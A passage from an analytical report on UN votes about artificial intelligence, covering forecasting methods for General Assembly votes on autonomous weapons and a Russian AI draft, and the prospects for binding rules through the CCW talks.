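Last year's votes predicted the total on autonomous weapons to within two votes. They predicted individual states' votes only slightly better than the baseline did, because of the switches described earlier. The committee vote correctly predicted every state's vote except Burundi's.

The panel vote barely helped predict votes on the Russian draft because only four states had voted no or abstained on the panel. AP (2026) reports that only the United States and Paraguay voted no. Both also opposed the Russian draft. The news aggregator Particle.news' *UN General Assembly Appoints 40-Member Scientific Panel on AI After Recorded Vote* lists Tunisia and Ukraine as the two abstentions.

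The outer space rule could have removed almost half the baseline's errors, but only if all 49 opponents of the outer space text also voted against the AI draft. A forecast that got every yes and no vote right but never predicted an abstention would have scored only 0.55.

PRE considers only the single most likely vote, so it treats a forecast of 51 percent the same as one of 99 percent. The Brier score uses the probabilities themselves. For one state it is:

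B = (p_yes − o_yes)² + (p_abstain − o_abstain)² + (p_no − o_no)²

Each p is the forecast probability, and each o is 1 for the vote the state cast and 0 for the other two options. The score for a whole vote is the average of all the states' scores. It runs from 0, for a perfect forecast, to 2, for a forecast that gave a wrong vote a probability of 1 for every state. Some researchers use a two-outcome version that runs from 0 to 1, so scores from different papers may not be comparable.

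Suppose a forecast gives a state 0.7 for yes, 0.2 for abstain and 0.1 for no. If the state votes yes, the score is 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.14. The score is 1.14 if it abstains and 1.34 if it votes no.

Forecasting a certain "yes" from every state scores 0.15 on autonomous weapons and 1.14 on the Russian draft. A forecaster who knew only the exact totals for the Russian draft in advance could give every state the same 43, 26 and 31 percent chances, which would score 0.65. Giving each choice one-third would score 0.67, so when a vote is this divided, knowing the totals barely helps to predict how any particular state will vote.

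### Why one scale fails on military AI

On many contested texts, the United States and Israel vote one way and Russia and North Korea the other. The United Nations list for 2025 shows that Russia and North Korea supported an Arab text on nuclear proliferation in the Middle East, while the United States and Israel opposed it. The positions were reversed on one paragraph of the Japanese draft. But all four states, along with Burundi, voted against the military AI text that year.

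A standard one-dimensional model can't represent this pattern, because it requires the probability of a yes vote to either rise or fall along the whole scale. If the probability falls toward the American end, the model can correctly predict no votes from the United States and Israel and an abstention from Argentina, the three states closest to that end in Voeten's 2025 estimates. But it will wrongly predict yes votes from Russia, North Korea and Burundi, and from the other four states that abstained. It therefore makes at least seven errors, compared with the baseline's ten, so its PRE is at most 0.30.

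Reversing the slope would work only if Russia, North Korea, Burundi, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia were the seven lowest states on the scale, but Russia, at least, has not usually been near the bottom.

Chupilkin's results allow an estimate of Russia's average position over 2001–2025. GPT-5 had an average position of −0.167 and an average distance from Russia of 0.248. The gap between two averages can't exceed the average distance, so Russia's average was at most +0.081. Claude Sonnet averaged 0.240, with an average distance from Russia of 0.182, so Russia's average was at least +0.058. Russia therefore averaged about +0.07, close to the zero point of the scale, while the United States averaged about +2.24. Russia may have moved down since, but its long-run average is far from an extreme.

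### Unfolding models

An unfolding model allows states at both ends to oppose a text. It gives the resolution its own location on the scale, δ (delta), and support falls as a state's distance from that location grows in either direction:

Z = −b(θ − δ)² + ε

Here b sets how quickly support falls. The ideal point θ, the noise ε and the two cutpoints work as in the standard model.

Suppose a hypothetical text is at +0.5, with b = 1 and cutpoints of −2.5 and −2. A state at +0.5 votes yes with probability 0.98. That probability falls to 0.84 for states at −0.5 or +1.5, and to 0.02 for states at −1.5 or +2.5, which vote no with probability 0.93. No standard one-dimensional model could produce this fall in support on both sides of the text.

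For military AI, though, this only partly improves the fit. Many developing countries that voted yes probably lie below Russia on the general scale, so a model that explains their votes by their closeness to the text would also predict a yes from Russia.

The reasons for opposing the text don't fit an unfolding model well either. Unfolding models suit cases where states at one end of a scale think a text goes too far and states at the other end think it doesn't go far enough. The Arms Control Association connects the American vote with President Trump's call to win a "race" for global dominance in AI. Russia opposed a binding instrument on autonomous weapons in 2023. Both governments seem to dislike limits on their own forces, which would put them at the same end of a scale of support for military restraint.

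A second dimension for military restraint is therefore a better explanation, but the military AI votes alone can't establish one. With only five no votes in 2025, many different placements of states on that dimension would fit the data equally well. Researchers would need to add votes on other weapons, where more states disagree.

Sometimes a single fact about a state predicts its vote better than any scale. The same United Nations list shows that Argentina, India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan voted against the fifth preambular paragraph of the Arab text on proliferation. All but Argentina have nuclear weapons and are outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A forecaster who knew this could have picked out those four without estimating any ideal points.

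### Does the scale sort votes on the Russian draft?

The vote on the Russian draft looks much easier to predict with a single scale. The draft's known opponents are mostly Western states and their partners, and Russia is on the other side. The table compares the Federal Reserve's relative scores, which fix China at −1 and the United States at +1, with votes that are known or can be inferred.

| State | Score | Year of score | Vote on Russian draft |
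|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 2023 | No |
| France | 0.47 | 2023 | No, if it followed the EU statement |
| Austria | −0.31 | 2021 | No, if it followed the EU statement |
| Cuba | −0.52 | 2021 | Probably yes, since it spoke for the draft's aims |
| Russia | −0.91 | 2023 | Yes |

A single dividing line between Austria and Cuba sorts all five states correctly. The best single guess, "no" for every state, would get two wrong, so the scale has a PRE of 1. A single line would still work if Cuba were on the far side of China, as its unusual score suggests.

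A test on five states is very small, and three of their votes are inferred. The five include the sponsor and its leading critic, which almost any scale would tell apart. Chupilkin's separate estimates also place the United Kingdom, which opposed the draft, above Russia, but those two states are easy to tell apart too.

Most of the uncertainty is among developing countries, many of which vote much like China and so have similar scores. EconoTimes reports that Mexico voted yes, Zambia abstained and Paraguay voted no. The scale could explain these votes only if it placed the three countries in that order. It also doesn't obviously account for Zambia's concern about funding. For now, the evidence supports using the scale to predict which states will vote no, but not which developing countries will abstain.

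### Forecasts from machine learning

Published machine-learning work has addressed similar tasks, but not this exact one. *Benchmarking LLMs for Political Science* (Liang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced UNBench, a test built from Security Council records for 1994–2024. In one part, a language model reads a draft resolution and votes as a particular member's representative. This part covers 1,162 drafts and 17,430 votes, or 15 per draft. In another part, the model predicts whether each of 1,978 drafts was adopted.

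A model that scores well on UNBench, which uses Security Council records, might not predict General Assembly votes well. Council members negotiate each text knowing that any of five governments can veto it. The Assembly has no veto and 178 more members, many of which rarely explain their votes. A model may also have read about the result during training, a problem known as leakage. A fair test would use only drafts from after the model's training data ends and give the model each state's earlier votes as well as the new text.

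Others treat voting as a network that changes over time. *DyG-Mamba* (2024) reports scores between 52 and 74 for ten methods on a dataset called UN Vote. In tests of this kind, a model usually has to tell real links between states from false ones, and guessing scores about 50. Two of the methods scored around 97 on a parliamentary dataset but only 53 and 64 on UN Vote. The UN Vote scores are for predicting links between pairs of states, so they can't be compared with the 93 percent baseline for individual votes on autonomous weapons.

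In the experiment described earlier, Chupilkin used Assembly texts but instructed each language model to judge the proposal on its content and not to represent any country.

Those answers would be very inaccurate forecasts of some states' votes. Chupilkin selected 2,104 resolutions that the United States opposed and that China and Russia, or earlier the Soviet Union, supported. The table shows how often each model also voted no, and so would have matched the American vote.

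| Model | No votes on the 2,104 texts | Matches with US vote |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 28 | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 96 | 5% |
| Gemini | 245 | 12% |
| DeepSeek | 997 | 47% |

*Match rates are the author's calculations.*

These results show that a prompt needs to name the country whose vote the model is predicting, because many texts combine a widely shared aim with provisions that some governments reject. For example, all four models supported a resolution on the right to food that passed by 187 to 2 in 2020 with the United States opposed. The models were not asked to predict the American vote, so the results don't measure their forecasting ability.

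The same data provide a baseline for each state. On contested resolutions that passed, Mexico voted yes 92.6 percent of the time, Indonesia 91.4, Brazil 87.5, China 84.8 and India 82.6. A machine-learning system that predicts Mexico's votes with 92 percent accuracy therefore does no better than always predicting yes. Developers should report accuracy separately for no votes and abstentions, and compare it with the accuracy of repeating each state's last vote.

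### A forecast for the Russian draft in plenary

The plenary is due to vote on the Russian AI draft in December 2026, according to Kommersant. The forecast below covers ten states and uses information up to 5 December. It assumes that all ten take part and that the text doesn't change.

Six of the ten states have a known committee position, so their forecasts start from the 0.93 repeat rate from 2025. Russia wrote the draft, and the United States and Japan opposed it along with most of their allies, so all three get higher figures. Paraguay's is slightly above 0.93 because it also voted against the AI panel. Mexico's stays close to 0.93 because it voted yes but asked for respect for the panel's existing mandate. Zambia's is lower because sponsors or donors could meet its demand for money.

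Forecasts for Argentina, Brazil, India and Ukraine need a different starting point, because the accounts of the committee vote do not give these states' positions. If all 36 opponents identified earlier voted no, the other 147 participating states cast 79 yes votes (54 percent), 47 abstentions (32 percent) and 21 no votes (14 percent). Those percentages can serve as the starting point for the four states.

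Brazil and India are much closer to China than to the United States on the general scale, so their chance of voting no should be below that average. India gets a higher chance of abstaining than Brazil because India votes yes less often overall and has abstained on several military AI questions.

Argentina and Ukraine should be much more likely than the average state to vote no. Argentina joined Israel and the United States in opposing the trade text at the same November 2026 meeting. In 2025, Argentina and the United States cast the only votes against a digital technology text, according to the United Nations list. Ukraine withheld support from the AI panel because of one Russian expert, and this time Russia is the main sponsor.

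| State | Yes | Abstain | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Mexico | 0.92 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Brazil | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| India | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Zambia | 0.12 | 0.86 | 0.02 |
| Argentina | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.85 |
| Ukraine | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| Paraguay | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.95 |
| Japan | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.97 |
| United States | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 |

*Author's forecast. Russia's zero is rounded from a very small probability.*

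The most likely vote in each row should be right for eight or nine of the ten states. If the probabilities are well judged, the expected Brier score is about 0.21. If every state casts its most likely vote, the score will be 0.08. A forecast that used the overall shares from the committee vote as the probabilities for all ten states would then score 0.64.

A good score on all ten countries would partly reflect which countries were chosen, because six of them have a reported committee vote or wrote the text. Argentina, Brazil, India and Ukraine test the forecast better, with an expected score of 0.37. Most of that comes from Brazil and India, whose committee votes would be the most useful new information before the plenary. An offer to fund travel for poorer countries' delegates would raise Zambia's chance of voting yes to perhaps 0.5.

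The forecast for the whole Assembly is about 80 yes votes, 57 no votes and 46 abstentions, with a 97 percent chance that the text passes by simple majority. If nothing else changed, opponents would have to persuade 23 supporters to abstain or 12 to vote no to defeat it. On the 2025 texts on autonomous weapons and military AI, no state that voted yes in committee switched to a no vote or an abstention in plenary. A few supporters could switch this time because the Russian draft is more disputed than either of those texts, but 12 switches would be surprising.

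## From a voting majority to binding rules

On 29 October 2026, 163 states voted in the First Committee for negotiations on autonomous weapons. Three weeks later, CCW members met in Geneva to decide whether to begin them. About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). The members agreed to two more years of talks, with no commitment that the result would be legally binding.

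### What a yes vote costs

A yes vote commits a government to very little, and the wording often reduces that commitment further. In 2025 the sponsors asked the CCW only to finish a set of elements for an instrument. The 2026 text went further and called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument", according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). But an instrument can be a treaty or a set of voluntary guidelines, so a government that wanted only guidelines could still vote yes. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted no in committee in both years.

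Several governments that accepted these resolutions have resisted a treaty. India voted yes in committee in 2025, but in September 2026 its ambassador asked for more time to deliberate, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom did not vote against the 2025 resolution or abstain. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Politico report in which two EU diplomats name all three among the countries that resisted binding rules that November.

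In an older and even clearer case, North Korea voted in committee in October 2016 for talks on a treaty banning nuclear weapons, then stayed away from the talks and kept its weapons.

### The steps after a resolution

| Step | What it takes | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiating mandate | Consensus in the CCW, or a majority vote in the Assembly | Any one CCW member, or a large enough minority in the Assembly |
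| Adopted text | Consensus in the CCW; elsewhere, whatever the negotiators' rules require | Any one CCW member; elsewhere, it depends on those rules |
| Signature | A decision by each government | That government, for its own country |
| Ratification | Usually approval by the national legislature | The legislature, for its own country |
| Entry into force | A minimum number of parties, which is 20 for a CCW protocol | Nobody alone, if enough other states ratify |

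Opponents may be able to stop a treaty for everyone until negotiators adopt a text. After that, each government decides only for itself whether to join. Supporters can therefore create a treaty without their opponents, but it won't bind states that never consent to it. A state that signs must not defeat the treaty's purpose while it considers ratification.

For this reason, governments often fight hardest over the decision rule. A state that expects to lose on substance can agree to negotiations on condition that they run by consensus, which lets it keep a veto until the end.

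### How many states drop out

Four earlier efforts to create a binding treaty began with a vote in the General Assembly. The tallies below are from plenary votes, except the vote adopting the nuclear ban, which took place at a separate UN conference. The numbers of signatories and parties are from 2025.

| Treaty | Early vote | Vote on the finished text | Signatories | Parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
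| Arms trade | 153-1-24 (December 2006) | 154-3-23 (April 2013) | 130 | 116 |
| Nuclear weapons ban | 113-35-13 (December 2016) | 122-1-1 (July 2017) | 95 | 74 |
| Cybercrime | 79-60-33 (December 2019) | No vote (December 2024) | 72 | — |
| Tax cooperation | 111-46-10 (December 2023) | Due in 2027 | — | — |

The Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons, is the closest precedent for autonomous weapons. The 2006 resolution on an arms trade treaty was about as modest as the first one on autonomous weapons. It asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views and set up a group of experts. The United States cast the only no vote. In 2009, under President Obama, it agreed to a negotiating conference but insisted that the conference make decisions by consensus.

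The conference failed in July 2012, when the United States and others asked for more time. A second attempt failed in March 2013 because Iran, North Korea and Syria objected. Supporters took the finished text to the Assembly, which adopted it on 2 April. The same three states voted against it but could no longer block it.

Votes on the finished text of the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013 predicted fairly well which states would join, with some large exceptions. The United States voted yes and signed but never ratified, and President Trump renounced the signature in 2019. China abstained but joined in 2020. India and Russia, which also abstained, have not joined.

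Supporters of the nuclear weapons ban never sought consensus with nuclear-armed states. The First Committee approved negotiations in October 2016 by 123 votes to 38, with 16 abstentions. All the nuclear-armed states and nearly all their allies then boycotted the talks, which is why the vote to adopt the treaty in July 2017 was nearly unanimous. The Netherlands, the only NATO member to take part, cast the single no vote. None of the 38 states that voted no in committee had joined the treaty by late 2025.

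The cybercrime convention took the opposite course. Russia proposed it in 2019, and the United States and the EU's members voted no, partly because they already had a European treaty on the subject. After losing the vote, they stayed in the negotiations, where they could not block a text alone because adopting one required only a two-thirds majority. They won safeguards for human rights, and the negotiators agreed on the text by consensus in August 2024. The EU and the United Kingdom signed the convention in Hanoi in October 2025, but the United States did not. It needs 40 ratifications to take effect.

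The 2019 vote on the cybercrime resolution looks a lot like the November 2026 vote on Russia's AI draft, which also won 79 votes. The cybercrime resolution later led to broad agreement, so a divided start under Russian sponsorship doesn't rule that out for AI. But the cybercrime resolution set up negotiations that opponents had a reason to join, and the AI draft did not.

African states led the push for a UN tax convention. Between the Second Committee votes of November 2023 and November 2024, no votes fell from 48 to 9, abstentions rose from 9 to 46, and yes votes stayed at 125. EU members accounted for most of the change.

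This is not evidence of growing support. The first vote was on whether to begin work on a convention, and the second was on terms of reference that a majority had already agreed to. Voting no again would have achieved little, while abstaining let opponents stay in the talks without endorsing the plan. The United States left the talks in February 2025.

The two treaties in force show roughly how far the number of parties can fall short of the number of yes votes. The Arms Trade Treaty had 75 percent as many parties in 2025 as it had yes votes in 2013. The nuclear ban had 61 percent as many after eight years. If 100 states voted for a treaty on autonomous weapons, the same rates would produce between 61 and 75 parties. Two treaties are limited evidence for a forecast, but a total near that range is more plausible than 163 parties, which would match the yes votes of October 2026.

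### The text agreed in September 2026

The CCW's group of experts had worked since 2024 under a limited mandate from members to formulate, by consensus, elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", as quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The group reached agreement overnight on 4–5 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years.

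The report describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapons system, which the group had never agreed on. It affirms that humanitarian law applies to these weapons and that complying with it requires human control and judgment. It also lists measures to reduce risks and preserve accountability. Its elements are not binding, as Panama's delegate pointed out.

Getting Russia and the United States to agree was expensive for the other side. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) says that the two countries, among others, insisted on weakening provisions that had wide support. The final version has no references to:

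- the design and development of the weapons
- ethical considerations
- predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability

The text also covers only humanitarian law, whereas earlier versions covered international law as a whole. Brazil regretted the loss of clearer language on prohibitions, including a ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. Ireland regretted the loss of the requirement for a new legal review after a weapon is modified.

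These cuts removed much of what a treaty would add to existing law. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) told the September meeting that the report mostly restated general rules and lacked the operational guidance that developers and armed forces need. The ICRC still thought the text was a good enough basis for negotiations, and so did most supporters of a treaty.

By September 2026, 76 countries had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft, up from 42 a year earlier. Of the 76, 70 were CCW members. They made up 55 percent of the CCW's 128 members, which is a majority but would fall short of two-thirds if the others voted no. The CCW decides by consensus, so neither threshold matters formally.

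### What the November conference decided

Four versions of the next mandate were in play before the conference ended.

| Version | Aim | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | Negotiate a protocol | 25 days in 2027 |
| Elmer Schialer of Peru, chair of the relevant committee | Negotiate a draft protocol | 15 days each in 2027 and 2028 |
| United States | Discuss optional guidelines | Five years |
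| **Agreed mandate** | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | Report in 2028 |

The first version comes from *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026), in the newsletter of Lex International, a Geneva advocacy group. The group has criticized the opponents of negotiations, so the newsletter's judgments deserve some caution, but its wording and dates for the outcome match the news agencies' accounts.

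Russia blocked the agenda on the opening day of the conference, before anyone could debate a treaty. Diplomats had expected Russia to object to the custom of letting observers such as the EU speak, according to *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026). The delegates spent the week in informal sessions, and Tariq Rauf, a former official of the UN's nuclear agency, told Deen that they never formally adopted an agenda or rules of procedure.

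Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia also refused to accept the word "negotiate". Rauf adds that the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" was removed at Russia's insistence. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that supporters of a treaty gave way in the last hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

The mandate leaves the legal status of the instrument open. A group of experts first has to agree on a text by consensus, and CCW members then have to decide, also by consensus, whether to adopt it as a binding protocol. Russia or the United States could stop the process at either point, or let it produce guidelines.

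Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded to AP that one could see the glass as half empty. For supporters, the gain is that the next group will work on an instrument and has a deadline for a report, whereas Washington had wanted five years of talks on guidelines. The deadline covers only the report, and nothing happens automatically if the group misses it.

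### Where the main powers stand

The table draws on the September transcript and on reports from November.

| State | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| United States | Clarify how existing law applies, with a long mandate and expert subgroups; prefers optional guidelines |
| Russia | Existing law is enough, and each state should choose its own forms of human control |
| Israel | Continue discussions; the September text doesn't prejudge what comes next |
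| China | Develop rules within the CCW, under a mandate acceptable to all |
| India | Continue deliberating; rules must not hinder research or peaceful uses |
| United Kingdom | A new CCW mandate that keeps the consensus; reportedly resisted binding rules |
| France | Ready to negotiate an instrument; wants a document with binding and non-binding parts |
| Germany | An "international instrument" instead of a binding protocol |
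| Italy | Refine the September text in negotiations on a future instrument |

China's position is the least clear. In its four-sentence September statement, it didn't say whether new rules should be binding. Russia and the United States were already resisting openly, so China had no need to choose. Its repeated abstentions in the Assembly suggest mild opposition, but China alone would probably not block a final text that Russia and the United States both accepted.

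India may be more of an obstacle than its yes vote in 2025 suggested. In an AFP report published by The Express Tribune as *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, Lex International named India, the United States, Russia and Israel among the key opponents of negotiations. India itself spoke more mildly in September, praising the agreed elements as a strong foundation and proposing that states use the CCW to compare how they apply those elements at home.

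The large European states are closer to the supporters than to Russia, but they are not leading the campaign. Seven governments proposed a protocol, and the only European ones were Austria, Belgium and Ireland. France told the September meeting that it could accept a negotiating mandate but would also accept whatever could win consensus, which offers supporters little help against a determined opponent.

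Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count halfway through the November conference. The count is consistent with Reuters' figure of about 100, but higher than the 76 states counted in September, partly because the question was different. A government can want binding rules in principle without being ready to start negotiating them on a particular text.

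Much of this support came through group statements. Brazil spoke for 47 states in September, in coordination with Ireland and Norway, and Algeria spoke for the African members of the CCW. Such statements are a stronger signal than a vote in New York because they name the next step, but a government that signs one hasn't agreed to any particular rule.

### Moving the talks to the Assembly

SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, expected that states would have to extend, adapt or replace the existing forums at the end of 2026. They chose to extend the CCW's work, which postpones the question of moving to another forum until at least 2028, unless the supporters lose patience sooner.

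The main argument for moving talks from the CCW to the General Assembly is that any CCW member can veto a decision. In the Assembly, 98 yes votes would give a resolution a two-thirds majority even if 49 states voted no, and only five did in October 2026. An earlier report by Human Rights Watch lists four faults in the CCW: members lack a common purpose, they decide by consensus, they set no deadlines, and some threaten the participation of others. The November conference provided examples of all but the lack of deadlines.

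An Assembly process would also include at least 65 UN members that don't belong to the CCW, and it could cover uses outside armed conflict, such as policing, which don't fit easily into a convention on weapons of war.

Some of the strongest objections to moving the talks elsewhere come from states that want a treaty. South Africa asked in September for a clear negotiating mandate, but warned that splitting the talks could deepen divisions. South Korea argued that the process needs all the major military powers. India and Russia opposed parallel sets of rules, a position that also protects Russia's veto.

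Singapore's delegate said that many states would see a binding treaty as the gold standard, but that one without the countries that build and operate these weapons would hardly be effective. The nuclear ban treaty supports that view, because none of its 74 parties has nuclear weapons. But China joined the Arms Trade Treaty seven years after abstaining, so a major power can still join after the vote.

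Governments that want a treaty could also take a third route and negotiate among themselves, outside both forums. They did this for antipersonnel mines in 1997 (the Ottawa process) and for cluster munitions in 2008 (the Oslo process). Rauf thinks the most committed states are increasingly willing to try it with autonomous weapons if the CCW stays blocked, and that much depends on what the talks of 2027 and 2028 produce.

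Recent events have made that route less attractive by showing that states may leave a weapons treaty they have ratified when their security gets worse. Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025. Later that year Lithuania, Estonia, Finland, Latvia and Poland gave notice that they would leave the mine treaty, because of the threat from Russia. Four of those five countries had abstained on autonomous weapons in the Assembly in 2024.

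The most likely route to the Assembly is probably the one used for the Arms Trade Treaty. Supporters would take part in the CCW talks until 2028, then bring the text to New York if only a few states blocked it. This would keep military experts and most of the major powers involved for longer. But Russia and the United States would have spent two years weakening the text, so this route makes sense only if the result is worth adopting.

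Threatening to move negotiations out of the CCW could help even if nobody follows through. Supporters gave way in November because they thought the alternative was no mandate at all. If a majority were clearly ready to negotiate elsewhere, Russia and the United States would have to weigh a compromise in Geneva against a treaty written without them. Belgium hinted at this in October, when it warned that failure to adopt a treaty mandate would weaken confidence in the CCW.

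### Where the coalition could split

The division over whether rules should be binding is the one most likely to matter by 2028. Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand want a binding protocol. Norway and Switzerland also want binding rules but would accept guidelines or political commitments alongside them. France wants a similar mixture. Opponents could offer a short list of duties taken from existing law and put everything else in voluntary guidelines. Some of the 100 would probably accept that as progress, while others would see it as a way to avoid a treaty.

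A state that supports a treaty in the CCW in Geneva could abstain on the same treaty at the General Assembly in New York, so a forecaster should estimate the two separately. South Africa's warning means that a vote to move the talks out of the CCW might win fewer African votes than a vote to keep them there. Brazil called the CCW the best path but said its objective could not be "indefinitely postponed". Mexico and Austria also asked for a mandate in the CCW.

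**Definitions.** In September, delegates agreed on a description of the weapons, partly by keeping the wording flexible. Colombia and Ireland said the description should be read with an explanatory declaration by the chair. Italy called it broad enough to refine in later negotiations. Negotiators still have to decide which existing systems the rules would cover. A broad definition could include air defenses that many of the rules' supporters already own, while a narrow one might leave out most of the weapons campaigners worry about.

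The scope of any prohibition is a related problem. Governments that would accept a rule about human control may refuse to give up a whole class of weapon. The Red Cross wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people. It told the September meeting that both bans were still unresolved, and that the ban on unpredictable weapons had broad support in the expert group but was left out of the final text.

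The seven governments behind the protocol proposal come from Europe, Latin America and the Pacific, and none is a major military power. This makes it harder for opponents to dismiss the plan as one country's project, but African and Asian co-sponsors would help hold the wider majority together. Sponsors can also drive votes away. Ukraine, for example, has withheld support from texts with Russian sponsors or experts attached.

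**Access to technology.** Developing countries may support limits on weapons but object to rules that restrict the exports, chips or software they need for civilian purposes. India said in September that a future framework should not impede legitimate research or stigmatize new technology. Older treaties pair limits with promises, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does by promising members access to peaceful nuclear technology. A similar clause on AI might win votes from the Group of 77 but lose support from governments that want to control exports to their rivals.

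### No treaty talks on civilian AI

As of early December 2026, no General Assembly resolution on civilian AI has opened negotiations on binding rules. The two resolutions of 2024 encouraged governments to cooperate and share the technology's benefits. When the Assembly set up the scientific panel and the global dialogue in 2025, it limited both to non-military uses and asked the panel for reports that were "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Published accounts of the Russian draft of November 2026 don't mention a treaty either.

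A binding treaty on civilian AI exists, but it comes from the Council of Europe, a regional human rights organization. States outside Europe can join, and the United States signed it in September 2024. The treaty doesn't cover national defense.

UN members have not yet voted on whether to accept binding rules on civilian AI. Their consensus on the 2024 and 2025 texts is poor evidence that they would, because those texts included nothing that would restrict a government or a company.

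The tax talks show that developing countries can start treaty negotiations over the objections of most rich ones if they vote together. They did not vote together on Russia's AI draft. A proposal from the African Group or Brazil might do better, particularly if it offered money and access to computing power. To bind the companies that build the most advanced systems, it would still need China and the United States to join.
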